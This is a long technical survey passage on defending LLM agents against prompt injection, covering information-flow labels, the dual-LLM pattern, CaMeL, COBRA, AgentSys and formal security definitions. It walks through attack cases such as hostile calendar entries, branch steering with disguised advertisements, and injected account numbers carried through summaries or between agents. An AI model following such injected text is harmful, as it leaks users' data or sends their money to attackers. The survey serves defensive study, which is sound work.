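The travel results improved most with o1 because GPT-4o had often handled the variables badly, while banking improved much less. In 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, the right action depends on what the data contains, compared with 5% in the office workspace. Some banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocks the resulting payment as intended. A more capable model can't complete such a task unless the policy changes. The test left out the restricted answers from the meeting example, which might have helped with some of these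 tasks.

Both models are now old, and newer work gives the model more information about the rules. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) presents Prudentia, an agent that considers the labels and policies when it plans, so it can avoid steps that would lead to a blocked call. On the AgentDojo and WASP benchmarks, it completed more tasks with less human oversight than earlier systems that enforced the same policies without informing the model.

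### What an observer can still infer

In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined *noninterference*, a very strong form of secrecy. It requires that two starting states with the same public data but different secrets produce identical publicly visible results, so an observer learns nothing about the secrets.

FIDES guarantees a weaker property called *explicit secrecy*, which Daniel Schoepe and colleagues defined in 2016. Take the exact sequence of actions that the agent performed and treat it as a fixed function $g$, which turns the stored data before the run into the stored data afterwards. Write $d_1 =_L d_2$ if two sets of stored data have the same public part. Explicit secrecy requires that

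$$d_1 =_L d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) =_L g(d_2).$$

So changing a secret can't change anything public along the path the agent took. But the definition doesn't compare that path with the one the agent would have taken if the secret had been different.

Suppose an agent reads a confidential sales figure and uses it to choose which of two already public press releases to send a journalist. Explicit secrecy holds because neither release contains the figure. Noninterference fails because a journalist who knows how the agent chooses can infer whether sales were good. This is called an implicit flow, since the choice of action reveals the information, not the data sent.

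FIDES can guarantee explicit secrecy because every value has a label at least as restrictive as the labels of the data it came from, and the permitted-readers policy stops values labelled secret from entering public places. The policy checks the data in a call but not the reasons for making it. Costa and colleagues judged noninterference too restrictive for agents because an agent that had read any secret could no longer use a tool with publicly visible effects. Their definition of explicit secrecy also excludes side channels such as the timing of calls.

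*Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents with controlled permissions, involves a similar compromise. It combines labels conservatively but doesn't establish noninterference either.

Implicit flows can leak private facts. In Shim, Karim and colleagues' *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), agents did this through what they left out or declined to change, without writing down anything sensitive. Their defence, FlowSeal, labels records by owner and checks every attempt to write or share something. In a test with live Gmail and Notion accounts, it cut the rate of these leaks from 34.7% to zero. But FlowSeal relies on a language model, isolated from the conversation, to compare the protected records with the proposed output, so its protection isn't fully deterministic.

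### Who assigns the labels?

Somebody has to label which data is trusted and who may read it. Some of these labels follow from existing records. Costa and colleagues take the permitted readers of an email to be its sender and recipients, though somebody may have shared it more widely. Mail servers can often authenticate a sender's address. Documents with many editors and web pages with comments are harder to label.

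Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers, as an experimental feature in May 2026. A developer can label each item a tool returns or give the tool one integrity label that covers everything it returns. If the developer does neither, the result can inherit the labels of the tool's inputs. Inheriting labels works for a tool that only transforms text, but a tool that fetches something new needs its own label.

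According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), the framework treated unlabelled tool results as trusted and public, so one forgotten label could let a stranger's text trigger any action. Microsoft's documentation now gives the default as untrusted and public, and describes it as failing closed. The default does fail closed for integrity, but not for confidentiality. If a developer forgets to label a tool that returns customer records, the framework treats those records as public, and a publishing tool that checks only confidentiality would publish them.

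Data can also be labeled as more trustworthy than it is. Microsoft worked with GitHub to label what an agent retrieves from code repositories. Content from public repositories is labeled public and untrusted, and content from private ones is labeled private and trusted. This is convenient, but it means trusting everyone who can write to a private repository, including contractors, and any outside text they paste there. In the AgentDojo test, FIDES treated bank transaction amounts as trusted. One task asked the agent to change a password if it saw a suspicious transaction, and the agent changed it because one amount was large, without looking at the description. Anyone who sends a payment chooses its amount, so a real bank's agent would need a stricter label.

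Tools from other suppliers create more work. Microsoft sends labels through MCP's metadata fields and offers a gateway for servers that don't provide any. For each tool behind the gateway, someone must describe the structure of its results, write a function that carries labels from arguments to results, and choose or write a policy. When a server does supply labels, they are only as reliable as the server.

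*APPA* (2026) lets developers label their tools gradually. When a result comes from an unlabelled tool, APPA keeps the part of the label it can establish and a list of the sources that are still unlabelled. This shows what information is missing, which a default value would hide.

### Following single values and estimating influence

In the AgentDojo test, the trusted-context policy did not check the labels on arguments. An agent could therefore decide in a trusted context to pay a bill and take the account number from a variable containing untrusted text. The stricter policy also requires trusted arguments, so under it the agent couldn't pay any bill that arrived from outside.

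ROPE, a system by Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), applies a separate rule to each sensitive argument. It accepts values from the user's request, from an authenticated source that the user named, or from protected records such as the log of completed payments. Before the agent starts, a language model selects the rules for the task based on the request and other trusted information. Before each call that changes something, ordinary software checks that the sensitive value appears in full in an accepted source.

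If the user asks the agent to pay the invoice in a particular supplier's email, ROPE allows the account number to come from that email, provided the mail system has authenticated the sender. An account number that appears only in someone else's email fails the check, even if that email is made to look like the supplier's. ROPE would still accept a false number if a criminal had taken over the supplier's mailbox and sent the email from there.

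Ma and colleagues tested ROPE with GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn, another benchmark for agents under injection. ROPE reduced the attack success rate from 49.6% without a defence to 0.3%, but it also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 46.7% to 36.7%. With Progent, which writes rules for tool calls from the user's request, the agent completed only 6.7% of tasks. ROPE's developers ran the comparison, but the difference in task completion is plausible because many of the values these tasks need appear only after the agent has started reading.

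Some researchers have also tried to measure how much one piece of text influences another inside the model, because assuming that everything influences everything blocks a lot of harmless work. Costa and colleagues mention a method that finds the messages a response actually depends on and generates the response again from those alone, so the new response can have a less restrictive label. *GIF* (2026) labels individual tokens and estimates how strongly each affects the output. It also tests a language model as the judge of whether to allow an action. Using such estimates can permit more tasks, but security then depends partly on their accuracy.

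NeuroTaint, which Cai, Wen and Tang (2026) describe in *Ghost in the Agent*, looks for influence after a run has finished. It compares the meaning of texts to find paraphrased content, and it tests whether the agent would still have made a call if the suspicious source had contained something neutral. On a benchmark of 400 scenarios that the researchers built, NeuroTaint achieved an F1 score of 0.928, compared with 0.522 for a baseline based on FIDES. (An F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.)

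The comparison measures how well each system explains where an action came from, which isn't what FIDES is for. FIDES can block a call because untrusted text is in the conversation, without knowing whether that text caused the call. NeuroTaint gives investigators more precise information, but only after the action has happened.

### Commands on a computer

Coding agents often work through a shell, a program that runs typed commands. An email tool has predictable effects, but one shell command can start other programs, read hundreds of files and contact several servers. Software can't reliably work out these effects from the command's text.

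Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, describe a shell that observes them as they happen. It records which files a command opens and which network addresses it contacts, and joins their labels to the label of the agent's conversation. If $F$ is the set of files opened and $E$ the set of addresses contacted, the command's label is

$$\ell_{\text{command}} = \ell_{\text{conversation}} \sqcup \bigsqcup_{f \in F} \ell(f) \sqcup \bigsqcup_{e \in E} \ell(e).$$

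When the agent passes variables to the command, FLOWSH includes their labels too. It keeps file changes in a temporary layer until the command finishes, then applies them if the policy allows it. Otherwise, the user can approve or discard all the changes together. A network request can't be undone, so FLOWSH checks each one before it goes out, even if it only fetches a page.

Kim and colleagues tested FLOWSH with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks and on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. They compared it with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee safety. FLOWSH needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed office task and 22.5 times fewer on Terminal-Bench. It also completed fewer tasks, by 7.9 percentage points on the office tasks and 9.7 on Terminal-Bench. The test used an approver who never made a mistake, so it doesn't show how well people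 would respond to the remaining requests.

FLOWSH without an approver blocked all 40 attacks that reached a model, while the permissive sandbox blocked none of the 51 it was tested on. Kim and colleagues assumed that the attacker controlled everything the model wrote after reading the hostile text, so FLOWSH's result doesn't depend on the model resisting the attack.

Without someone to approve exceptions, the policies prevent much of the work that combines untrusted data with confidential data. FLOWSH completed only 6 of 27 runs of such office tasks without an approver, compared with 21 of 27 with one. It completed all 24 runs without an approver when the data was either all trusted or all public. An assistant that reads both outside email and internal files would routinely need to combine untrusted and confidential data.

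### Labels that outlast a conversation

FIDES discards its labels when a run ends, so a policy check in a later session may treat a note saved from a hostile web page as harmless. FLOWSH avoids this for files by storing each label with the file. *MemLineage* (2026) does the same for an agent's memory, so an entry derived from outside content keeps its label in every later session.

Tracking the origin of data is harder when agents condense their experience into short notes, as they often do. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, finds that information about sources is usually the first thing to disappear. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how text from an outsider can then come back in a later task looking like the user's history or an earlier confirmation. It proposes that the platform store the source and trust level separately from the note, so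 that rewriting the note doesn't erase them.

An agent may still need to act on something it learned from an untrusted source. In *PerMIT* (2026), the system displays the stored text and creates a trusted copy if a person or, in some versions, a language model confirms it. The label on a stored memory never changes, so the original stays untrusted. Machine-checked proofs cover the rules for these labels, but they can't establish that the confirmation was wise.

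A single long conversation can also lose the record of where text came from. When the conversation nears the limit of what the model can read, the agent's program asks a model to summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic summaries in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The program inserted every summary as a user message. A stranger's text could therefore move from a tool result into the place where other software expects the user's own words.

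This undermines defences that derive permissions from the user's request. Fei and colleagues tested Progent in a case where the user had already given the account number for the rent. An attacker's notice then listed a different account as ordinary data, and the user later asked the agent to pay the rent. When Progent derived its policy from a leading model's summary, the policy allowed the attacker's account in 91% of cases. The policy never allowed that account when Progent used the user's own words. Progent normally writes its initial policy once per session. Fei and colleagues changed it to write one for each request, because the agent could otherwise complete only 12% of the later tasks.

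A better summary would only partly help. The leading models usually flagged injected instructions, but rarely flagged an account number written as plain data. Fei and colleagues prove a limit for any system that sees text without knowing who wrote it. Let $p_L$ be the probability that the system allows a value from a genuine record, and $p_A$ the probability that it allows one from an attacker's imitation. Then

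$$p_L - p_A \le TV(P_L, P_A),$$

where $P_L$ and $P_A$ are the probability distributions of the text the system reads in the two cases, and $TV$ (total variation distance) measures how far apart they are, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely distinguishable. If the imitation is perfect, the distance is zero, and the system must accept the false value at least as often as the genuine one.

In the proposed remedy, the agent continues from the summary, while the permission system receives the user's original messages, each with a cryptographic tag that the program attached when the message arrived. If a message is missing, altered or out of order, the system grants no permissions. In 40 AgentDojo runs under attack with this setup, no attacker's action succeeded. However, the tags protect only what the user wrote. If the user asks the agent to take an account number from a bill, the software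 still has to authenticate the bill's sender.

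## Does splitting the agent into two models keep it safe?

The variables and quarantined model in FIDES both appeared earlier in Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), which describes a design with two language models and ordinary software. The *planning model* receives the user's request and chooses tool calls, but never reads untrusted content. The *quarantined model* reads untrusted content and has no tools, because Willison expects an attacker may take control of it at any moment. The software, which Willison calls the controller, runs the tools and stores their results under names such as VAR1. The planning model sees the names but not the text.

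### Sending the boss a schedule

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, use the example of an assistant with access to a mailbox and a calendar. The user asks it to "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe". In Willison's design, the request would go through these steps:

1. The controller passes the user's request to the planning model.
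2. The planning model requests today's calendar entries. The controller fetches them, stores them as VAR1 and tells the planning model that VAR1 is ready.
3. The planning model asks for VAR1 as a tidy schedule. The controller puts the real entries into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the answer as VAR2.
4. The planning model requests an email to John Doe's address with VAR2 as the body.
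5. The controller replaces the name VAR2 with the text and sends the email.

Anyone who can send the user an invitation can put text in the calendar. Suppose an entry contains an instruction to forward the user's mail to a stranger. When the quarantined model reads the entry at step 3, the instruction can change only what that model writes in VAR2. The planning model never receives the instruction, so it still requests one email to one address. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), which defines such attacks in machine-checked mathematics, also concludes that an injection cannot add a call.

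The attacker can still change the email's contents. The schedule might leave out a meeting, give the wrong time for one, or include a request to the boss that appears to come from the user. John Doe would have little reason to doubt it, because the message comes from the user's account.

Private data can also leak without an extra call. In a case from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, the quarantined model has both the user's notes and the hostile text. It copies the notes into a reply, which the agent sends. The plan already included sending a reply, so a check on the list of calls would find nothing wrong.

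Willison also recognized that an attacker could try to persuade the user to copy private data to a website, because the controller displays the quarantined model's text to the user. The controller can remove links and images from that text, but this doesn't prevent the attack. Willison called the solution "pretty bad", mainly because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. A single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planning model would also undo the protection.

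### Why a summary is weaker than a name

Letting the planning model read the quarantined model's summary is unsafe, because an attacker who controls the quarantined model can put an instruction in the summary. A name like VAR2 can't carry an instruction, because the controller chooses it and would choose the same name whatever the calendar contained. But if the planning model sees only the name, it can't notice that a meeting has been cancelled and offer to tell the other participants.

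Willison lets the planning model see the quarantined model's answer in one case, when the answer has to come from a fixed list of categories and the controller has checked that it does. FIDES does much the same with its yes-or-no answers.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when a summary passes between agents. The system had three agents, each with its own planning and quarantined models. The user asked the first agent to summarise some job applications and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The first agent got the applications from a database agent, had its quarantined model summarise them, and put the summary into a written request to a notification agent.

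The notification agent's planning model read that request as its user's instructions. When the researchers placed a hostile entry in the database, the notification agent sent the summary to the colleague and then emailed the applicants' data to an outside address. The first two agents followed the same plans as they did without the attack. Each agent had kept untrusted text away from its own planning model, but the notification agent received the first agent's untrusted summary as a trusted request.

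Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents two channels, one for trusted instructions and one for data that the receiving agent's planning model can't read. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% when each agent protected only itself, and 0.0% with the two channels. The last two figures are so close that the demonstrated attack is a better argument for the fix than these results. Agents also completed fewer tasks with the fix, though only modestly fewer with the strongest models.

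### Six patterns and their costs

The two-model design is one of six patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend. All six follow the rule that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action. The researchers think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they rely on the current kind of language model, so each pattern limits what the agent can do.

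| Pattern | How it works | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Requests outside the list, and any reaction to a result |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Changing the plan in response to what it reads |
| Map-reduce | A separate, restricted model reads each document and returns a narrow answer, and another step combines the answers | Free-text findings, and comparing documents side by side |
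| Two models | The planning model handles untrusted text only by name | Decisions by the planning model that depend on the text |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a complete program that may call tools and quarantined models | Steps that nobody foresaw when the model wrote the program |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's message after turning it into, say, a database query | Details of the message that might have improved the answer |

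The map-reduce pattern limits an attacker particularly well when the model reading each file can give only a narrow answer. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices among many files and email them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can write a file that tricks the model into counting it as an invoice, but could have done the same with a fake invoice.

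Context minimisation defends against a hostile user. If a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds text meant to extract a large discount, the system turns the message into a search for current offers. It then deletes the message, so the manipulative text never reaches the model that writes the reply.

A developer can often choose between patterns or combine them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work through ten applications. Their email and calendar assistant could use plan-then-execute, two models or a program. They suggest an action selector and context minimisation for a customer service chatbot. They list only the two-model pattern for a software engineering agent, whose work is much less predictable.

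### Control flow and data flow

The schedule example involves two different kinds of integrity. Peters-Gill and colleagues define a control-flow plan as a program that determines which tools an agent calls, and in what order, from the results it receives along the way. An agent has *control-flow integrity* if it always stays within such a plan and the plan comes only from the user's request and other trusted information. Write $u$ for that trusted information, $v_1, \dots, v_k$ for the results so far and $c_{k+1}$ for the next call. Then

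$$P = \text{plan}(u), \qquad c_{k+1} = P(v_1, \dots, v_k).$$

An attacker can influence the results $v_1, \dots, v_k$ but not the plan $P$. The results may affect the next call by supplying its arguments, such as the body of an email, or by determining which branch of the plan the agent takes.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) defines *data-flow integrity* as the requirement that outcomes stay within what the user authorised, even when the agent's actions depend on untrusted data. If an attacker rewrites the schedule that goes to John Doe, the agent still has control-flow integrity but has lost data-flow integrity.

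### CaMeL

Willison's original design did not protect the arguments of a call. A planning model might use the quarantined model to extract an email address from untrusted text, then send a message to that address without seeing it. The attacker couldn't add a call but could choose who received the message. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a design called CaMeL that addresses this problem.

In CaMeL, the planning model writes a program in a form of Python from the user's request, before any model reads untrusted data. For the schedule, a simplified program might be:

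```
entries = read_calendar("today")
message = ask_quarantined("Format as a schedule", entries)
send_email("john.doe@company.com", message)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It tags each value with its origin and permitted readers, and checks the tags before each tool call, much as FIDES does with its labels. In this program, the address comes from the trusted request, while the message comes from the calendar, where anyone who can send an invitation can add text. A policy might allow the email only if the address is trusted and John Doe may read everything in the message. Under that policy, the interpreter would block the email if the address came from a calendar entry.

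The main difference is that FIDES's planning model chooses one call at a time, while CaMeL's writes the whole program at the start. Neither design can verify that information, such as the time of a meeting, is correct.

Tags can also miss implicit flows, such as when a hostile email influences which of two prepared messages the program sends. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* concludes that tags that follow data but not control flow are not enough for some plans.

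Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with OpenAI's o3, compared with 84% for an agent without a defence. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. No injection succeeded within its threat model, but the test used a fixed set of attacks. That result is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the design itself, which does not depend on how an attack is worded. CaMeL's developers found side channels that the policy checks do not cover.

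*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of ordinary agents. That is reasonable for o3, but CaMeL lost much more performance in two later tests with smaller models. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it completed 30.9% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 61.9% for the undefended agent. With GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 30.0% and 63.5%. The Gemini test allowed CaMeL three planning retries instead of the original ten, but the researchers who ran it put the result with ten at only about 35%.

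This is probably because CaMeL's planning model must write a correct program for data it has never seen, whereas an ordinary agent can look at an unexpected result and try something else. CaMeL should therefore benefit more than most defences from better models, at least on tasks whose steps are clear from the request, but it is much less suited to open-ended work.

### Agents that operate a screen

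Some agents use a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to these agents, which need far more complicated plans. The planning model can't see the screen, so it has to write instructions in advance for each possibility, such as a closed browser, a button in a different place or a cookie notice covering the page.

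CaMeL-NOVA repeats three steps. First, a quarantined vision model describes the screen. In a second call, a quarantined model checks the description against a condition in the plan, such as whether a cookie notice is visible, and answers true or false. The interpreter then follows the branch for that answer, which may include a click at coordinates the vision model supplied.

CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo averaged 52 lines and about four branches. CaMeL-NOVA's plans for screen tasks averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, and roughly half of each plan was fallbacks that a given run never used. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, the design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. It improved small open models' performance by up to 19%, probably because a stronger model did their planning.

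These branches give an attacker a new target. In an attack that Foerster and colleagues call *branch steering*, the attacker changes what the vision model reports so that the agent takes a harmful branch already in the plan. For instance, the attacker might make an advertisement look like a cookie notice. The plan has a branch for dealing with cookie notices, so the agent clicks the advertisement and arrives at the attacker's site. The page doesn't need to contain any instructions, and the agent never leaves its plan.

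The policies that protect CaMeL's data are hard to apply to clicks on a screen. A call to send an email has a clear meaning and a named recipient, but a click might open a preview or confirm a payment, depending on what the page has at that point. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code, and asking a second vision model to confirm the first one's answer. Both checks make an attack harder, but the researchers found attacks that exposed the limits of each.

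### COBRA's limits on each branch

Zingrillo and colleagues built STEER-Bench, a set of 101 tasks for measuring branch steering, and a defence called COBRA. In results from October 2026, attacks succeeded in 67 of 74 cases (90.5%) against an ordinary agent and 65 of 74 (87.8%) against CaMeL-NOVA, so fixing the plan in advance barely helped. None of the attacks succeeded against COBRA, which kept 97% of CaMeL-NOVA's utility on the benchmark.

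COBRA also starts with a branching program that the planning model writes from trusted information. Before the run begins, the planning model limits which sites the agent may contact, which tools it may call and which values it may send in each branch. When the agent enters a branch inside another, both sets of limits apply. A branch's permissions end when the agent leaves it.

Ordinary software enforces the limits by checking the requests that leave the computer, since a click has no clear meaning by itself. If a click makes the browser send a request that the current branch doesn't allow, the software blocks that request. It checks tool calls through the Model Context Protocol against the same limits, so an attacker gains nothing by moving an action from a web page to a tool.

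Suppose a user asks the agent to buy a certain cable from an online shop if it costs $50 or less. The plan has one branch for buying the cable and one for reporting that it's too expensive. The limits on the first branch might allow only a purchase from that shop with a price field of at most 50. A false price on the page could still make the agent take the first branch, because COBRA doesn't check the vision model's output. But if the outgoing request contained a price of $80, the software would block it.

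Some shops' checkout requests contain only an item number, so COBRA has no price to check and must rely on the screen, where a review or advertisement can imitate the shop's own text. Zingrillo and colleagues acknowledge that COBRA can't enforce a firm price limit in this case.

### What COBRA assumes about the plan

The limits protect the user only if they match what the user meant. The researchers compared the planning model's limits with ones they had written by hand in 30 cases, and the model's were right in 28. Of the other two, one blocked a permitted action and one allowed a forbidden action. An attacker can't cause such a mistake through a web page, because the planning model hasn't read any, but the attacker might be able to exploit a mistake the model has already made.

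If a task needs an important value that has no trusted source, COBRA asks the user for it before starting. It did so in 20 of 22 such cases, such as when a user wanted an order sent to a saved address but didn't provide it. In a follow-up test of 11 tasks, the agent finished ten when given the missing value. When the simulated user told it to use the stored record instead, it finished none, but stopped safely each time. For some tasks, the protection therefore depends on the user supplying information they may have hoped the agent would find.

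COBRA also needs an approved description of what each request to a website does. Without one, it can restrict which sites the agent contacts but not what the agent does there. In a separate test called WASP, COBRA without these descriptions blocked all five attacks that involved another site but none of the 14 that misused the site the agent was already on. With the descriptions, it blocked all 19. The limits could not cover two other attacks, which depended on the meaning of a comment the agent was allowed to post.

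Few websites publish such descriptions. The researchers' own tool for generating them covered every necessary operation in 18 of 25 tasks in one set and 18 of 26 in another. A person must still review and approve its output. COBRA's limits also don't count requests, so an agent might repeat a permitted payment unless the plan or the website prevents it.

The comparison with CaMeL-NOVA needs some care because Foerster and colleagues deliberately left out CaMeL's data policies. Zingrillo and colleagues note that CaMeL could enforce the same restrictions on ordinary tool calls with suitable policies. COBRA's developers also designed the benchmark, and aimed each group of attacks at one of COBRA's protections. When they switched off the relevant protection, 174 of the 199 attack cases succeeded, so the benchmark does test those protections. But attackers who are free to look for gaps between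 the protections would be a harder test.

COBRA's utility was also lower outside STEER-Bench. On a more varied set of 361 computer tasks, an ordinary agent with Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0%, while COBRA with the same model in both roles completed 38.8%. With Kimi K2.5, the rate fell from 42.1% to 25.5%. COBRA did better when GPT-5 planned for a small vision model, completing 36.8% of tasks compared with 23.5% for an ordinary agent, but that agent did not use GPT-5.

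Each system had up to five attempts at a task, but a user may not want to allow repeated attempts at a bank transfer. The researchers therefore tried merging five candidate plans into one before the run. Merged plans succeeded on the first attempt in 27 of the 55 tasks that had previously needed two to five. Merging roughly doubled the planning model's token use.

### Telling the planning model a little more

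If the planning model gets no information about the untrusted data, it can't adapt its plan to that data. Several designs from 2026 are meant to give the model more information without exposing it to everything an attacker has written.

On a web page, much of the useful information may come from the site itself. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) describes a system that replaces the untrusted parts of a page with placeholders such as "user comment" or "advertisement". The agent can still see the layout and the site's own text. Rewording an instruction doesn't help an attacker, because the agent never sees the attacker's text. But this only works if the system correctly identifies which parts are untrusted, and the agent can't use what the comments say unless something else reads them.

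*AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lets selected facts reach the main agent. Before the main agent calls a tool, it declares which fields it needs, such as a name and an email address. A temporary worker agent reads the tool's result in a separate conversation and returns only those fields. The system then discards the worker's conversation, so the rest of the result can't influence later steps.

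Removing old text matters because an ordinary agent rereads the whole conversation before every decision. In tasks where an undefended agent made four tool calls, attacks that first appeared in the first result succeeded 60.5% of the time, compared with 15.4% for those that first appeared in the second result and 5.9% for those in the third.

The boundary in AgentSys is looser than its list of declared fields may suggest. The software checks that the worker's answer is valid JSON, a standard format for structured data, but relies on the worker to supply the right kinds of values. A text field can also contain an attacker's words. Workers may call further tools, but another language model must approve any call that could change something. That model receives the user's request and the history of calls but not the raw results, which makes it harder to mislead. With the separate conversations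 alone, 2.19% of attacks on AgentSys succeeded on AgentDojo. Adding the approval model and a step that removes suspected instructions reduced this to 0.78%.

In *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), an Explore Agent reads the untrusted text and follows the progress of a Safe Agent, which has the tools. At each step, the Explore Agent may send a hint about what the Safe Agent needs next. The hint can be very short because the Explore Agent can see what the Safe Agent already knows. The limit was 100 characters in some tests and 200 in others. A detector also checks each hint for injected instructions.

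To fix a software bug, the agent with the tools needs some information from the bug report. Hu and colleagues tested agents on bug reports from GitHub, which anyone can write. A strict two-model agent whose planning model received nothing from the report fixed none of the bugs. Twin Agent fixed 62.5% and carried out none of the attackers' instructions in this first test. An undefended agent fixed 61.2% but carried out 97.0% of the attackers' instructions.

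The next table shows AgentDojo results from the two groups. They used different models, so only the figures within each group are directly comparable.

| Tested by | Model | Design | Tasks completed (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | No defence | 61.9 | 41.5 |
| Hu and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | CaMeL | 30.9 | 0.0 |
| Hu and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Twin Agent | 62.9 | 0.1 |
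| Wen and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | No defence | 63.5 | 30.7 |
| Wen and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | CaMeL | 30.0 | 0.0 |
| Wen and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | AgentSys | 64.4 | 0.8 |

Twin Agent and AgentSys completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL, and very few attacks on them succeeded. No attacks on CaMeL succeeded, and this result follows from its structure, at least for attacks that try to add a call. The security of the other two designs depends partly on how language models respond to text that an attacker may have influenced.

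Hu and colleagues assume that a short injection is unlikely both to get past the detector and to mislead a leading model. They tested this assumption with attacks designed for Twin Agent, in which the attacker could always make the Explore Agent pass on a chosen hint. The Safe Agent carried out the harmful action in 11 of 232 runs (4.7%). When they repeated those 11 cases five times each, none of the attacks succeeded again. They attribute the original successes to chance, which is plausible, but an attacker who can file many bug reports can try many times. They also acknowledge that the design has no formal guarantee.

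A hint also has room for much more than a yes-or-no answer. If it can use any of the 95 ordinary keyboard characters, 100 characters can carry up to

$$100 \times \log_2 95 \approx 657 \text{ bits},$$

compared with one bit for true or false. That is plenty for a false account number, which needn't look like an instruction to the detector or to the Safe Agent. The same number would fit in one of AgentSys's text fields. Both designs make it harder for a stranger to tell the agent what to do, but neither checks whether the stranger's facts are true.

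*DualView* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) addresses what happens when an agent saves untrusted text and reads it again later. An ordinary two-model agent may hide a web page behind a symbol, write the page's text to a file for the user, and then open the file the next day as trusted data. DualView keeps two views of what the agent stores. The agent still sees symbols in place of untrusted text, while the user sees the text itself, and the system keeps the two views in step as the agent uses its tools. The researchers report that this blocks stored attacks and leaves the agent nearly as useful as an unprotected one.

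Seoul National University's *DualView* is designed for personal agents such as OpenClaw, which read files, run commands, browse the web and write back to the user's computer. These agents constantly produce files that they later reread. FLOWSH labels files so that a later policy check can refuse an action, whereas DualView acts earlier, by hiding the text from the agent when it reopens the file.

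## What can be proved, and what can human approval add?

The tests of COBRA, Twin Agent and the other designs covered only attacks that somebody had thought of. A proof can cover every text an attacker might write and every way a model might react to it. But a proof needs an exact definition of a secure agent, and the obvious definitions don't suit agents.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, which Brijesh Dongol of the University of Surrey published in November 2026, starts with an assistant that replies to anyone's emailed meeting request with the user's free times. This assistant violates noninterference, which requires that nothing an outsider sees depend on private data, even though sharing free times is its job. A list of permitted disclosures would allow these replies, but someone would have to write a new list for every task. Dongol also chooses not to call an agent insecure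 whenever its model obeys a stranger. If a stranger's email orders the assistant to send the user's free times, the stranger learns only what an ordinary meeting request would have revealed.

### Comparing two agents

Dongol instead compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent. Both follow the same plan, which a trusted planner fixes before either agent reads untrusted text, and both send every tool call through the same runtime monitor. The only difference is that the reference agent's model never follows instructions in untrusted text. The real agent is *relatively secure* if it leaks only information that the reference agent also leaks.

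Write $Obs_A(d, e)$ for what the attacker sees when agent $A$ holds private data $d$ and reads the attacker's text $e$. Slightly simplified, the pairs of private data that the attacker can tell apart are

$$L(A) = \{(d_1, d_2) : Obs_A(d_1, e) \neq Obs_A(d_2, e) \text{ for some } e\},$$

and relative security requires that

$$L(\text{real agent}) \subseteq L(\text{reference agent}).$$

The meeting assistant passes because the attacker may use a different text against each agent. An order to send the calendar works on the real agent, and a polite request gets the same calendar from the reference agent.

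The idea comes from research on processors, which save time by running instructions before it is clear whether the program needs them. Researchers ask whether a processor that runs ahead leaks anything it wouldn't leak by running the program in order. Dongol adapted their definitions to agents and used them to judge 25 small examples. Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the results.

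### An account number, a calendar and a reset code

In one example, Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The agent looks up her account number, reads the email and shows her a summary. It also has a tool for fetching web pages, which this task doesn't need. The email comes from an attacker and leads the model to fetch a web address containing the account number, which sends the number to the attacker's server. The reference agent never fetches anything on this task, so only the real agent leaks the number, and it therefore fails.

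Dongol then has the monitor withdraw the fetching tool when the agent reads the email. The model can still request the page, but the monitor blocks the request, so the attacker sees nothing. This agent passes, and Alice still gets her summary.

Suppose Alice has authorised her agent to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting, and an email that isn't a meeting request gets the agent to send it anyway. The agent passes under the definition, although Alice didn't authorise this disclosure. Now suppose the agent also holds a private reset code from another task, and an email gets it to include the code in its reply. The agent fails, because no email would make the reference agent send the code.

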